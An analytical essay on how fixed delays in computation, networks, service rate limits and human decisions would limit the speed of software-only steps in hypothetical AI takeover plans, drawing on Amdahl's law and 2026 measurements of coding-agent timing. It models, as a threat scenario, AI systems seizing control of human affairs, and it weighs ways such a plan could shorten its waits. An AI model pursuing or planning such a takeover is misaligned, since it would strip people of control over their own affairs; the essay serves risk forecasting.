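# Fixed delays in the software-only steps of hypothetical AI takeover plans

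## Thinking time and fixed time in a software-only plan

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over human affairs that people never granted them and cannot take back. A takeover plan is the sequence of steps that would lead there. Writers on AI risk describe imagined plans to ask how much warning people would get and whether they could still respond. The answers depend largely on the order of events. Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the consequences of faster computing, remarks that time often matters only because it determines whether one thing happens before another. Opponents could do almost nothing about a plan that finishes in an afternoon, but a plan that takes a year gives them time to notice it, argue about it and act.

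Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a version of the scenario in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines 50 million minds in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They could divide their efforts among software design, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. He doubts that lacking bodies would stop them, since people already do many things for others they have never met.

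Only one item on that list, research on physical technologies, clearly requires hardware that does not yet exist. Much of the rest could be done in digital steps. A step is digital if nobody has to build or move a new physical object to finish it. Examples include writing a program, training an AI model on existing computers, renting more existing ones, and sending a message and waiting for the answer. Building a factory and growing cells in a dish are not digital steps. A digital step can involve people, such as waiting three days for an accountant's reply.

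### A mind for which the world is slow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a brain copied into software, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. At ten thousand times ordinary speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is sound, since four hours at ten thousand times human speed equal 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without a break.

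To such a mind, Bostrom writes, "events in the external world appear to unfold in slow motion". A friend drops a teacup, and the emulation watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup dropped from a height of one metre lands after 0.45 seconds, which at that speed would seem like an hour and a quarter, so it would have to be a short nap.)

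A world this slow handicaps a fast mind. *Superintelligence* offers a partial remedy, which *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises. The mind might cope by being very tiny or by being virtual, presumably because a tiny body can move quickly and a virtual mind deals with other software, which also runs at electronic speed. If virtual work avoids the slowness of the world, then a takeover plan made wholly of digital steps should run at about the speed of the mind behind it.

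The teacup story itself gives a reason for doubt. Ordering a replacement cup is a digital step. If the purchase takes five web pages in sequence, and the shop's computer takes a tenth of a second to respond to each, the order takes half a second, and the cup hits the floor before the shop confirms the order. To the emulation, each page would feel like a wait of nearly 17 minutes. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the same effect, extends the point to light, whose measured speed stays the same but which seems slower to a mind that thinks faster.

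*Superintelligence 5*, from the reading group's notes, has a similar oversight. It supposes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. That is right only if pages load instantly. If the search takes a minute at normal speed, with 54 seconds of reading and typing and 6 seconds of loading, the faster person needs 5.4 seconds to read and type but still waits 6 seconds for the pages. The search then takes 11.4 seconds, which is a little over five times faster.

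### Where software keeps its own pace

Sandberg's paper explains why some of this waiting is likely to last and some is not. Computing, he finds, is still far from its physical limits. Today's machines switch about a hundred thousand times more slowly than ordinary matter could without breaking up. But signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, and radio waves at very nearly the full speed, so communication delays can't be cut much except by bringing the two ends closer together. Bandwidth, the amount of data a line carries per second, can still grow a great deal, so a large file will arrive sooner in future. The answer to a short question sent across an ocean will not come back much faster than it does now.

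Faster machines spend more of their cycles waiting. If signals travel at speed v, a command to a device at distance L and its acknowledgement take at least 2L/v seconds, however fast the processors at either end are. A processor a hundred times faster therefore goes through a hundred times as many cycles before the acknowledgement arrives. Sandberg describes the world as sluggish and hard to coordinate for a fast controller. He chiefly had physical actuators in mind, but a program that sends a request to a distant computer faces the same problem.

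In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do, Amodei takes an economic approach and asks which factors limit what can be achieved once intelligence is plentiful. The first he lists is the "speed of the outside world". He writes that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, as do hardware, materials science, anything that involves communicating with people, "and even our existing software infrastructure". He adds that experiments often have to be done in sequence, each building on the last, so a large project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

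Including software on this list is a real concession from someone who expects AI to move very fast. The powerful AI of his essay takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this is roughly the speed of AI systems in 2024, which read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in perhaps 20. The same definition says that the response time of the software around the AI may hold it back, and he repeats this caveat word for word in his 2026 essay about takeover. For biology, he can point to cultures that take days or weeks to grow, but he gives no figure for software. He doesn't say whether existing software infrastructure would delay a fast AI by seconds or by weeks.

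### The duration of a single step

A little notation makes the disagreement easier to handle. Wall-clock time is time as an outside clock measures it, from the start of a step to its end. Part of it is thinking time, which shrinks when the AI thinks faster. The remainder is fixed time, which does not. Write c for the thinking time that the step would take at the speed of a skilled human, s for the speedup factor (how many times faster than that human the AI thinks) and w for the fixed time. The duration of the step is then

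T = c/s + w

A programming step might require six hours of thinking at human speed and four hours of fixed time to run tests. A human finishes in ten hours. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster needs 6/100 + 4 = 4.06 hours. Its thinking takes under four minutes instead of six hours, but the whole step is only about two and a half times faster.

| Speedup factor (s) | Thinking time (c/s) | Fixed time (w) | Wall-clock time (T) | Speedup of the whole step |
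|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 36 minutes | 4 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.17 |
| 100 | 3.6 minutes | 4 hours | 4.06 hours | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 seconds | 4 hours | 4.0006 hours | 2.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. Going from a hundred times human speed to Bostrom's ten thousand saves another three and a half minutes. Halving the fixed time would cut the step to 2.06 hours at s = 100, which no increase in thinking speed could do.

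This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 with added processors in mind. The part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speedup of the whole job. If a share p of the original duration gets faster by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which stays below 1/(1 − p) however large s becomes. In the table, p is 0.6, so the limit is 2.5. If one hour of a ten-hour job can't be shortened, speeding up the other nine a hundredfold cuts the total to 1.09 hours, which is about nine times faster, and no AI could make the job more than ten times faster.

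In his 2026 essay, Amodei says that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and he credits his imagined country with ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He is speaking of thought. By the law, an AI with s = 100 would have the same tenfold lead in finished work only on steps where fixed time is at most one eleventh, or about 9 per cent, of the total time a human takes. Some digital work may well meet this condition. Researchers can measure how today's agents (AI models run in a loop in which they decide, act through software and read the result) divide their time between thinking and waiting.

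The formula assumes that the AI does not think while it waits. If it does think while waiting, the step can take less than c/s + w, but never less than the longer of the two parts. This makes little difference at high speeds. In the example with s = 100, it would save at most 3.6 minutes.

A more serious reservation is that w depends on the method as well as the task. The four hours of testing might be twenty rounds of twelve minutes each, with a correction after every round. An AI that reasoned more carefully before each test might need only five rounds, or one hour. Suppose this takes ten times as much thinking, or 60 hours at human speed. At s = 100 that is 36 minutes, and the step takes 1.6 hours instead of 4.06. A fast AI can therefore save time by thinking more to reduce waiting, which seems to be the best reply available to someone who believes digital plans could be very fast.

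Sandberg and Amodei both leave room for quicker ways of doing a step. Sandberg warns against underrating what people gain by restating a problem, approximating the answer or "cheating" on the cases that matter. He cites an estimate that better algorithms have often brought 50–100% as much improvement as better hardware. Amodei expects other factors to heavily bottleneck intelligence at first, and expects intelligence to find more ways around them over time, though never to remove them completely. The formula therefore gives the duration of a step done in a particular way, and cannot rule out a quicker one. But finding a quicker way may take experiments, which also have fixed time.

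### Steps that wait for one another

Some steps in a plan can run at the same time, so the whole plan can take less time than the sum of its steps. Its shortest possible duration is the length of its critical path, the chain of steps that must follow one another and that takes the most time. Suppose an agent waits three hours for access to a computer, writes a program in one hour during the wait, and then runs the program on that computer for two hours. The plan takes five hours, and it would still take five if the agent wrote the program in a second.

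Sandberg uses the same idea to explain where Amdahl's law comes from. One processor needs about a thousand operations to add up a thousand numbers. With enough processors, all the pairs can be added at once, then the pairs of results, and so on, giving the total after about ten rounds. Other calculations can't be split up this way. His example is the paths of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where the position of each at any moment depends on where all three were just before. However many processors are added, a calculation takes at least as long as its chain of dependent operations, a limit Sandberg calls an insurmountable barrier for that problem.

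Fixed delays limit what an AI gains by running many copies of itself at once. Amodei expects the computers that trained a powerful model to be able to run millions of instances of it. A hundred copies can start a hundred independent tests together and wait once, while a single fast mind with a single machine would wait a hundred times. But extra copies don't shorten the wait when each test depends on the result of the one before. *Superintelligence 5* similarly observes that ten people looking for the same fact would find it only a bit sooner than one.

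A forecast for a whole plan therefore requires T for each step and a judgement about which steps must wait for others. The judgement is harder to obtain because nobody knows what such a plan would contain.

### Three kinds of fixed time

Nearly all the fixed time in digital steps comes from machines computing, rules that services set, or people deciding. Which of these causes a delay matters for a forecast.

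The physical kind of delay comes from machines computing. A program takes time to run, a signal takes time to cross a cable, and training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. An AI's thinking is also computation, but its speed is already included in s, so the only computation that belongs in w is the work of other programs that the AI has to wait for. More or faster hardware and better algorithms shorten these delays, and according to Sandberg, computing is still far from its limits. As programs get faster, the travel time of signals will make up a growing share of the remaining delay.

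Online services impose some delays by policy. A service may cap the number of requests a user can make in an hour, which is known as a rate limit, or process certain jobs only once a day. The service chooses these limits, usually to share out capacity or contain abuse, and can change them quickly, unlike delays set by the speed of light. This makes them hard to predict years ahead. A company worried about fast automated activity can also lengthen a waiting period.

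The time people take to decide is mostly a matter of habit, although sleep is biological and the law sets some waiting periods. People keep office hours, leave messages unanswered over the weekend and put decisions off until the next meeting. A counterparty is a person or organisation whose action a step must wait for, and its delay has little to do with how long the decision itself requires. A manager may take three days to give an approval that needs two minutes of thought. People can change these habits quickly when a matter is urgent, and the wait disappears where an organisation hands the decision to software.

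Amodei treats laws and human institutions as a separate limit on what AI can do, and says that a well-behaved AI would not want to get around them by breaking laws or harming people. The AI in a takeover plan is by assumption not well behaved. The delays that ordinary users face from rules, habits and human decisions are therefore weaker evidence about such a plan than physical delays or the running time of a program, which is the same for everyone who runs it on the same machine.

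## Generating, compiling and testing: how AI agents spend their working time

An AI agent that writes software alternates between producing text, which is thinking time, and waiting for other programs to run, which is fixed time. Several research groups published measurements of this division in 2026, and the share of time that agents spent outside the model ranged from about 1 per cent to 73 per cent. If thinking took no time at all, an agent that waits 1 per cent of the time could become nearly a hundred times faster, but one that waits 73 per cent of the time would become less than one and a half times faster.

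### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To choose each token, the model runs a long series of calculations on all the text so far, including the tokens it has just written. It can't begin the tenth token before it has finished the ninth, because the ninth is part of the input for the tenth. Running more copies of the model therefore does not speed up the writing of any one piece of text.

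*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post written when NVIDIA's H100 was the newest AI chip, estimates how long a model takes to write one token. Most of the calculations are matrix multiplications, which combine large tables of numbers. On the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, a multiplication big enough to make good use of the hardware takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in sequence. Two hundred multiplications take 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens per second. This limit applies to a single piece of text. The same chip can serve many users at once, each at 50 tokens per second.

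Measured speeds are of the same order. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed real programming sessions from September 2025 to June 2026 and found median speeds of 46.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 33.9 for OpenAI's, Codex. These figures include the wait before the first token. Once Codex had started writing, its median speed was 61.3. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured between 70 and 127 tokens per second for five models, the fastest being a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. At 127 tokens per second, one token takes about 8 milliseconds.

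So a model can generate a token in less than 20 milliseconds. That estimate assumes multiplications that keep the chip busy, which is the economical way to serve many users at once. According to the post, an A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication. Two hundred of those would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second, although this ignores other delays, such as fetching the model's parameters from memory. A provider can therefore generate tokens faster by using its chips less efficiently. Software techniques such as speculative decoding also help. A method that needs less computation guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together, so one pass through the layers can yield more than one token.

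### Where the factor of ten thousand comes from

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on superintelligence, gives a much higher number. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. By the page's estimate, a computer could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike.

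This claim is about how fast physics would allow a machine to carry out human-style thought if someone built suitable circuits for it. The page presents it that way and warns that it doesn't predict how many transistors a simulated neuron would need. The estimate of 50 tokens per second describes how fast an existing model on an existing chip gets through all the calculations behind each token. The same kind of transistor is used in both cases, but the forum post puts the arithmetic for one token at between 100 billion and a trillion operations, many of which have to wait for others, so a billion switches per second do not produce anything like a billion thoughts.

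For the near future, the lower number is the better guide to the speedup factor s. One commenter on the post equates 50 tokens per second with perhaps 20 words per second, compared with one word per second for a person typing quickly. That gives a factor of 20, within the range of 10 to 100 that Amodei assumes for powerful AI.

However, words per second are an imperfect measure of thinking speed. According to another comment, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 could match the top players only with far more thinking time than the players. An agent can also write much faster than a person and still finish later, because it writes more or makes more attempts. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) report that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they think should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds.

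Special hardware could greatly increase s. An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replies to the post with a design that gives each of a model's 175 billion connections its own multiplier. The engineer estimates that it would run about a million times faster than the brain and need some 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Another participant objects that a single chip with a million billion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the chip's parts could synchronize at most about 300,000 times per second. The engineer answers that the multipliers would be spread over thousands of smaller chips, with a group of chips handling each layer, but concedes that slower machines with shared hardware make far more economic sense.

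I would not want to rule such machines out — 

but a chip built around one model's connections would do nothing for a compiler, which runs on an ordinary processor.

### One cycle of a coding agent

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. If a user asks the agent to fix a bug, the model might first write a command to open a file. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes a change to the file. In many programming languages, a compiler has to translate the changed code into a form that the machine can run. A test program runs the code on known cases and prints any failures, the model reads them, and the cycle repeats.

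Zhu's team gathered logs of this process from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily research. The logs cover about 4,300 sessions and 430,000 tool calls. On average, the agent answered a request after 8.8 rounds of generation and 10.8 tool calls, which together took 4.3 minutes. In the median round, the model had about 119,000 tokens of earlier text in its context, received 875 new tokens and wrote only 214. The service stores its calculations on the earlier text, so the model doesn't have to process that text again.

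Tools took 59.8 per cent of the response time and generation took 41.0 per cent. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, presumably because some of the work overlaps. Response time runs from the user's request to the agent's final answer and excludes the time that agents sat idle while users read and typed.

The median tool call took 0.3 seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for the median stretch of generation. But the 4 per cent of calls that lasted more than a minute accounted for 85 per cent of the tool time, which works out to about half of all response time.

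The split between generation and tool time in a typical request is therefore very different from the split in the total. Median generation time was 28.8 seconds per request, and median tool time was 0.3 seconds. At the 99th percentile, generation took 13.6 minutes and tools took 34.4 minutes. If the model generated output instantly, most requests would finish almost at once, but the longest would still take half an hour or more. The steps of an ambitious plan are probably more like the longest requests than the typical one.

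Codex spent much of its tool time waiting for programs to finish. For about 253,000 of its calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the full duration of the call with the time the command took. These calls lasted 418 hours in total, and three quarters of that time (315 hours) went to a tool that sends input to a running command or waits for it to end. About a fifth of the 418 hours was overhead around the commands, such as starting a shell or waiting for permission to proceed.

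In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the programs were doing. They ran Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on a local graphics chip, for 111. Tests took 73.3 per cent of shell-command time with Haiku and 44.5 per cent with GLM. Installing software packages took around 10 per cent. The agents mostly read files in the first third of a run, then turned to running commands.

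Each task ran in its own container, a sealed-off environment with all the software the task needed. Setting up the container and starting the agent took 31–48 per cent of the total time, tools took 13–24 per cent and the model took 40–45 per cent. A faster model would not have shortened the other 55–60 per cent. Start-up happens once per task, so its share of the time shrinks as tasks get longer. Three minutes of start-up is 30 per cent of a ten-minute task and less than 1 per cent of an eight-hour one.

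### Why the measurements disagree

The share of time that tools take depends most on the kind of work. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents four scientific problems, such as estimating the distances of galaxies from images or predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agents had to find a suitable specialist model, write code for it and run it on a graphics chip within 5, 10 or 20 minutes. Tools took 54 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on which language model the agent used.

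In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues found almost the reverse. They ran Claude Code with two mid-sized open models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The model took 71–98 per cent of the time and tools the remaining 2–29 per cent. Tools took the smallest share on DABStep, a set of data analysis tasks, and the largest on GAIA, whose questions require the agent to search the web. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, tools took up to 17.7 per cent.

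Agents that operate a computer through its screen are at the far end of the range. They look at a screenshot, decide where to click, click, and look again. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two such agents on 39 tasks, using OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 and o3 models, and found that taking screenshots and carrying out actions took only about 1 per cent of one agent's time and 3 per cent of the other's. Nearly all the rest was model work, mainly planning the next action and checking the last one, so faster models would speed these agents up a lot.

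Tools also take up a smaller share of an agent's working time when the model is slow. Yuan's team ran its models on two H100 chips. In one test, 15 agents sharing the hardware each got about 30 tokens per second. With 25 agents, the memory overflowed and the speed fell to about 10. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) tested three harnesses and found tool shares from 13 to 48 per cent. The highest share was on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks on which Yuan's team had measured at most 17.6 per cent. Park's team used a version of Qwen that activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it probably writes much faster than the models in Yuan's study. The harness also differed, so speed may not explain the whole gap.

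Even within a single study, generation speed alone does not determine the share of time spent on tools. In the scientific tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 and a mid-sized Qwen model both wrote at about 84 tokens per second, but tools took up 73 per cent of Sonnet's time and 59 per cent of Qwen's. Sonnet took fewer steps per minute and spent more of its time executing code.

The remaining disagreement comes from what researchers count as a tool. An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a second agent that reports back to it. The logs record this as a tool call, although most of the time may be spent on another model's thinking. In Yuan's GAIA runs, the average call to a sub-agent lasted between 5 and 15 minutes. Zhu's figure for tools also includes sub-agents and questions to the user, so it overstates the time that programs took. Park's team counted the harness separately, at up to 9 per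 cent of the total. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that tools took 16–37 per cent, but the 16 per cent came from a test with simulated databases, which the researchers had set to take at least two seconds to reply.

### What instant thinking would gain

If work outside the model takes a share f of the time, then by Amdahl's law the whole job can become at most 1/f times faster, even if the model thinks instantly. The table applies this to each study. Its last column gives the share of time spent outside the model if the model were ten times faster and nothing else changed. This speedup is relative to the models used in each study, whereas s is relative to a human.

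| Study | Work | Share outside the model | Greatest speedup from instant thinking | Share outside a model ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Running scientific models | 54–73% | 1.4–1.9 | 92–96% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday programming | 59.8% | 1.7 | 94% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Software repairs, with start-up | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 | 92–94% |
| Park and colleagues | Software, command-line and research tasks | 13–48% | 2.1–7.7 | 60–90% |
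| Bai and colleagues | Web search and databases | 16–37% | 2.7–6.3 | 66–85% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five mixed benchmarks | 2–29% | 3.4–50 | 17–80% |
| Abhyankar and colleagues | Operating a computer by screen | 1.1–3.3% | 30–94 | 10–26% |

The last column shows why a measured share is not a constant. In a 100-minute job, tools might take 20 minutes and the model 80. If the model becomes ten times faster, it takes 8 minutes, the job takes 28, and the tools' share rises from 20 to 71 per cent. If the model becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 20.8 minutes and the tools' share is 96 per cent. Bai and colleagues make the same point about their own field, where agents spend a larger share of their time waiting for tools as models get faster.

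The speedups in the table are probably a little too low for studies that count sub-agents as tools, since a faster model would speed up the sub-agents too. They are also based on the assumption that a faster agent would otherwise work in the same way, and there is some evidence against this. In the scientific tasks, the smallest Qwen model wrote at 127 tokens per second and the largest at 70, but they completed a similar number of steps per minute, 7.2 and 6.1. The small model used its extra speed to take more and shorter steps in each run.

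### Shorter waits

Engineers can cut the time that programs take by caching, which means saving the results of earlier work, such as a set of installed packages, for reuse. An incremental build applies this to compiling. If an agent changes one file out of a thousand, the compiler processes only that file and the ones that depend on it. Neither method helps the first time, and a change to a file that all the others depend on can force a full rebuild.

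Tests often don't depend on one another, so an agent can spread them over many machines. Six hundred tests of one second each take ten minutes on one machine and 30 seconds on twenty. The whole set can't finish faster than its longest test, so if one test takes four minutes, the set takes at least four minutes however many machines the agent uses.

Start-up time may be the easiest to remove. In the *AgentCgroup* measurements, most of it went to adapting each container's files to the host machine's user accounts, which takes longer for larger containers. An agent working in an already prepared container would skip most of that wait.

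An agent can also wait less often. Zheng and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the tasks with Haiku and 97 per cent of those with GLM included at least three runs of the same test command in a row. The longest series had 56 runs. These repetitions took 7.4 per cent of the time with Haiku and 20.5 per cent with GLM, and an agent that got its corrections right sooner could save part of that.

More thinking before each action seems to reduce the number of cycles, at least for some models. On a data analysis benchmark, Yuan and colleagues ran Google's Gemma model with and without a stage of written reasoning before each action. It averaged 18 cycles per task with reasoning and 109 without, largely because the version without reasoning kept trying to edit files and failing. The effect was much weaker for Qwen. On the three main problems in the scientific tasks, Sonnet 5 made 14 tool calls per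 run and finished in 244 seconds, while the largest Qwen model made 31 calls and took 342 seconds. Sonnet's results were slightly worse, so it may have needed fewer calls and less time partly because it did less work.

Checking one's work, by contrast, can lengthen a run. When Wiedmann's team gave a mid-sized Qwen model a tool that scored its current answer, its results improved markedly, but the average run grew from 346 to 453 seconds. An agent that needs its software to work the first time has a reason to run more tests, even if it must wait for each one.

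### Starting before the decision

A tool can also start running before the model has finished deciding to use it. Bai and colleagues built a system that asks the model, right after its first token of reasoning, which tool it is about to call. Qwen3-32B named the right tool in 75–99.6 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. But on the GAIA benchmark, it predicted the call's exact inputs only 7.6 per cent of the time at the start of its reasoning, 61 per cent after four fifths of it and 97.5 per cent at the end. The system therefore waits until the model seems confident, runs the predicted call in the background and discards the result if the prediction is wrong.

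The gains were modest. On GAIA, the median time per question fell from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds, and the 95th percentile fell from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, even perfect prediction would make the agent at most 1.58 times faster, because tool calls took only 36.6 per cent of the time.

This method saves less time as thinking speeds up, because the wait for a tool can only overlap with thinking that is still going on. If a tool takes five seconds, an early start can save all five when the model reasons for ten seconds, but at most a tenth of a second when it reasons for a tenth of a second. Guessing also suits searches better than actions with lasting effects, since an agent can ignore an unneeded search result but can't take back a message it has sent.

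Running several calls at once avoids this weakness, but the opportunities are limited. According to Bai and colleagues, only 15–25 per cent of tool calls on GAIA and SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, could run in parallel with the call before them, because the others needed the earlier result. If all calls took equally long and every fifth one ran alongside the one before it, tool time would fall by a fifth. In the logs Zhu's team collected, agents averaged only 1.2 calls per round, so they ran few calls together in practice.

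### From minutes to days

All these studies timed jobs that took minutes or at most a few hours, and larger projects could divide their time differently. The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, came to 535,496 lines in 11 days. At ten tokens per line, writing out the code once would take about 5.4 million tokens. A single model writing 50 tokens per second could produce that in 30 hours, about a ninth of the 11 days. The rest of the time had to cover reading the old code, reasoning, discarded drafts, builds and tests, and several agents may have worked at the same time.

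The forecast depends heavily on how much of the critical path was builds and tests, which can't be worked out from the two totals. With instant thinking, the port would have taken five and a half days if builds and tests made up half of the critical path, or about 26 hours if they made up a tenth.

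## Network delay, rate limits and the fixed cycles of online services

Most of the compilers and tests in the last section ran close to the agent, often on the same machine. An ambitious plan would probably also need services that other people run, such as a code host, a bank or an app store. The agent has to wait for its messages to travel to the service and back. The service may also limit requests per hour, or act only at certain times. These waits range from a tenth of a second to several weeks.

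### How long a message takes

At the 70 per cent of light speed that Sandberg gives for optical fibre, a signal covers about 210,000 kilometres per second. Brodsky (2025), writing for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, gives a slightly lower speed of 203,000. Now take a server 10,000 kilometres from the agent, a little more than the distance from Paris to Tokyo. A question and its answer together cover 20,000 kilometres, so the round trip takes at least

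20,000 km ÷ 210,000 km per second ≈ 0.095 seconds

or 95 milliseconds. A mind 100 times faster than ours would experience this as a pause of nine and a half seconds. At 10,000 times our speed it would seem like 16 minutes. On an outside clock it is a tenth of a second in both cases, and a plan can afford a great many of those.

The delay adds up when each request depends on the previous answer. Suppose an agent must read 10,000 records on the distant server, and each record contains the address of the next. The agent can't request a record until it has read the one before, so reading them all takes 10,000 round trips, or about 16 minutes, even if the agent thinks instantly. If it had all the addresses at the start, it could send the requests together and get the answers in little more than 95 milliseconds, provided the line and the server could handle them.

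Running the work closer to the server also reduces the delay. If the agent can rent a computer 10 kilometres from the server and run a small program there, each round trip takes less than a tenth of a millisecond and the whole trail takes about a second. The agent then needs only one long-distance round trip, to send the program and receive the result. Trading firms rent space beside stock exchanges' computers for the same reason.

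Such delays would barely slow today's agents. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the model typically wrote for 5.7 seconds at a time, so a 95-millisecond round trip after each stretch would add less than 2 per cent to that time. A model 100 times faster would write for only 57 milliseconds at a time, which is shorter than the round trip.

Real networks are slower than the speed of light in fibre allows. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) reports that existing cables in the United States could connect the 120 largest population centres by routes typically no more than a third longer than a straight line. A large content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites near their users, had servers near both ends of 51 per cent of the mapped cable routes, but its round trips came within 25 per cent of the minimum time for the cable's length on only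 11 per cent of the routes.

Loading a web page takes longer because it needs several exchanges in sequence. The browser looks up the site's address, opens a connection, agrees on encryption and then asks for the page. An article from RIPE Labs puts the total delay at about 37 times the minimum the speed of light allows. Infrastructure slows each round trip by a factor of about three, and removing that slowdown would bring the total down to around ten times the minimum. If the factor of three held over 10,000 kilometres, a round trip would take about 200 milliseconds, and the trail of 10,000 records would take 33 minutes instead of 16. These measurements are several years old, and newer protocols open a connection in fewer exchanges.

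### Sending a large file

A file's transmission time is its size divided by the line's data rate. One terabyte is 8,000 billion bits, so a line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours, to transmit it. The signal's travel time is negligible in comparison. For small messages, most of the delay is travel time. A thousand-byte question takes 8 microseconds to transmit at the same rate and then 48 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres.

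| Rate of the line | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

A customer can shorten the transmission time, though not the travel time, by paying for a faster line or dividing a file among several lines. Transmission time should also fall as bandwidth grows. Sandberg cites a rule of thumb that users' bandwidth grows by 50 per cent a year, and six years of such growth would cut the 2.2 hours to about 12 minutes. An agent can avoid part of the wait by compressing the file, or by processing it where it is and sending only the result.

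### Token buckets

Many services limit their users' requests with a method called the token bucket. A token here is permission to make one request, not one of the text tokens that a language model writes. The service keeps a count of tokens for each user, which starts at the maximum, B. Each request uses one token. If none are left, the service refuses the request and often states how many seconds to wait. It adds new tokens at a steady rate, r, whenever the count is below B.

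A user who starts with a full bucket can make the first B requests at once. The rest have to wait for new tokens, so N requests take at least

T = (N − B)/r

when N is larger than B. With an allowance of 5,000 and a refill rate of 5,000 per hour, a million requests take (1,000,000 − 5,000)/5,000 = 199 hours, or a little over eight days. The user has to spend each token as soon as it appears to achieve this. Tokens don't accumulate above B, so an agent that waits a week before it starts still has only 5,000.

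The formula includes neither the agent's thinking speed nor distance. At this rate, a new token arrives every 0.72 seconds, which is enough time for seven round trips of 10,000 kilometres each way. An ordinary hourly limit can therefore delay a long series of requests far more than the speed of light does.

### Two published limits

GitHub, the largest host of program code, lets other programs read and change its data through an API. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* sets an hourly allowance of requests for each user. The whole allowance renews at once when the hour is up, instead of tokens being added steadily. A million requests at 5,000 per hour need 200 allowances, and the last becomes available 199 hours after the first, so the result is the same as for the token bucket.

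| Use of GitHub's API | Requests per hour | Time for 10,000 requests | Time for 1,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without logging in | 60 | 6.9 days | 1.9 years |
| Creating content | about 500 | 19 hours | 83 days |
| Logged in | 5,000 | 1 hour | 8.3 days |
| Through an approved app of a large business customer | 15,000 | under 1 hour | 2.8 days |

The limit on creating content applies in addition to the others and covers actions on the website as well as through the API. GitHub also allows no more than 100 requests at the same time. It restricts bursts within the hour by allowing 900 points per minute for each part of the API, where a read request usually counts as one point and a write request as five. GitHub says the limits are meant to prevent abuse, including floods of requests intended to put the service out of action, and to keep the API available for everyone.

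Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket algorithm that limits access to the company's AI models. For Claude Opus 5.5, customers on the lowest standard tier can make 4,000 requests and receive 400,000 tokens of text per minute. Those on the highest can make 13,000 requests and receive 2 million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, one copy of a model writes 3,000 tokens per minute, so the lower limit is enough for about 133 copies writing continuously and the higher one for about 667. If the model wrote ten times faster, a tenth as many copies would use up the allowance. The limit therefore caps the total thinking an agent can do per minute with a rented model, however fast the model is, but it would not apply to an AI running on its own computers.

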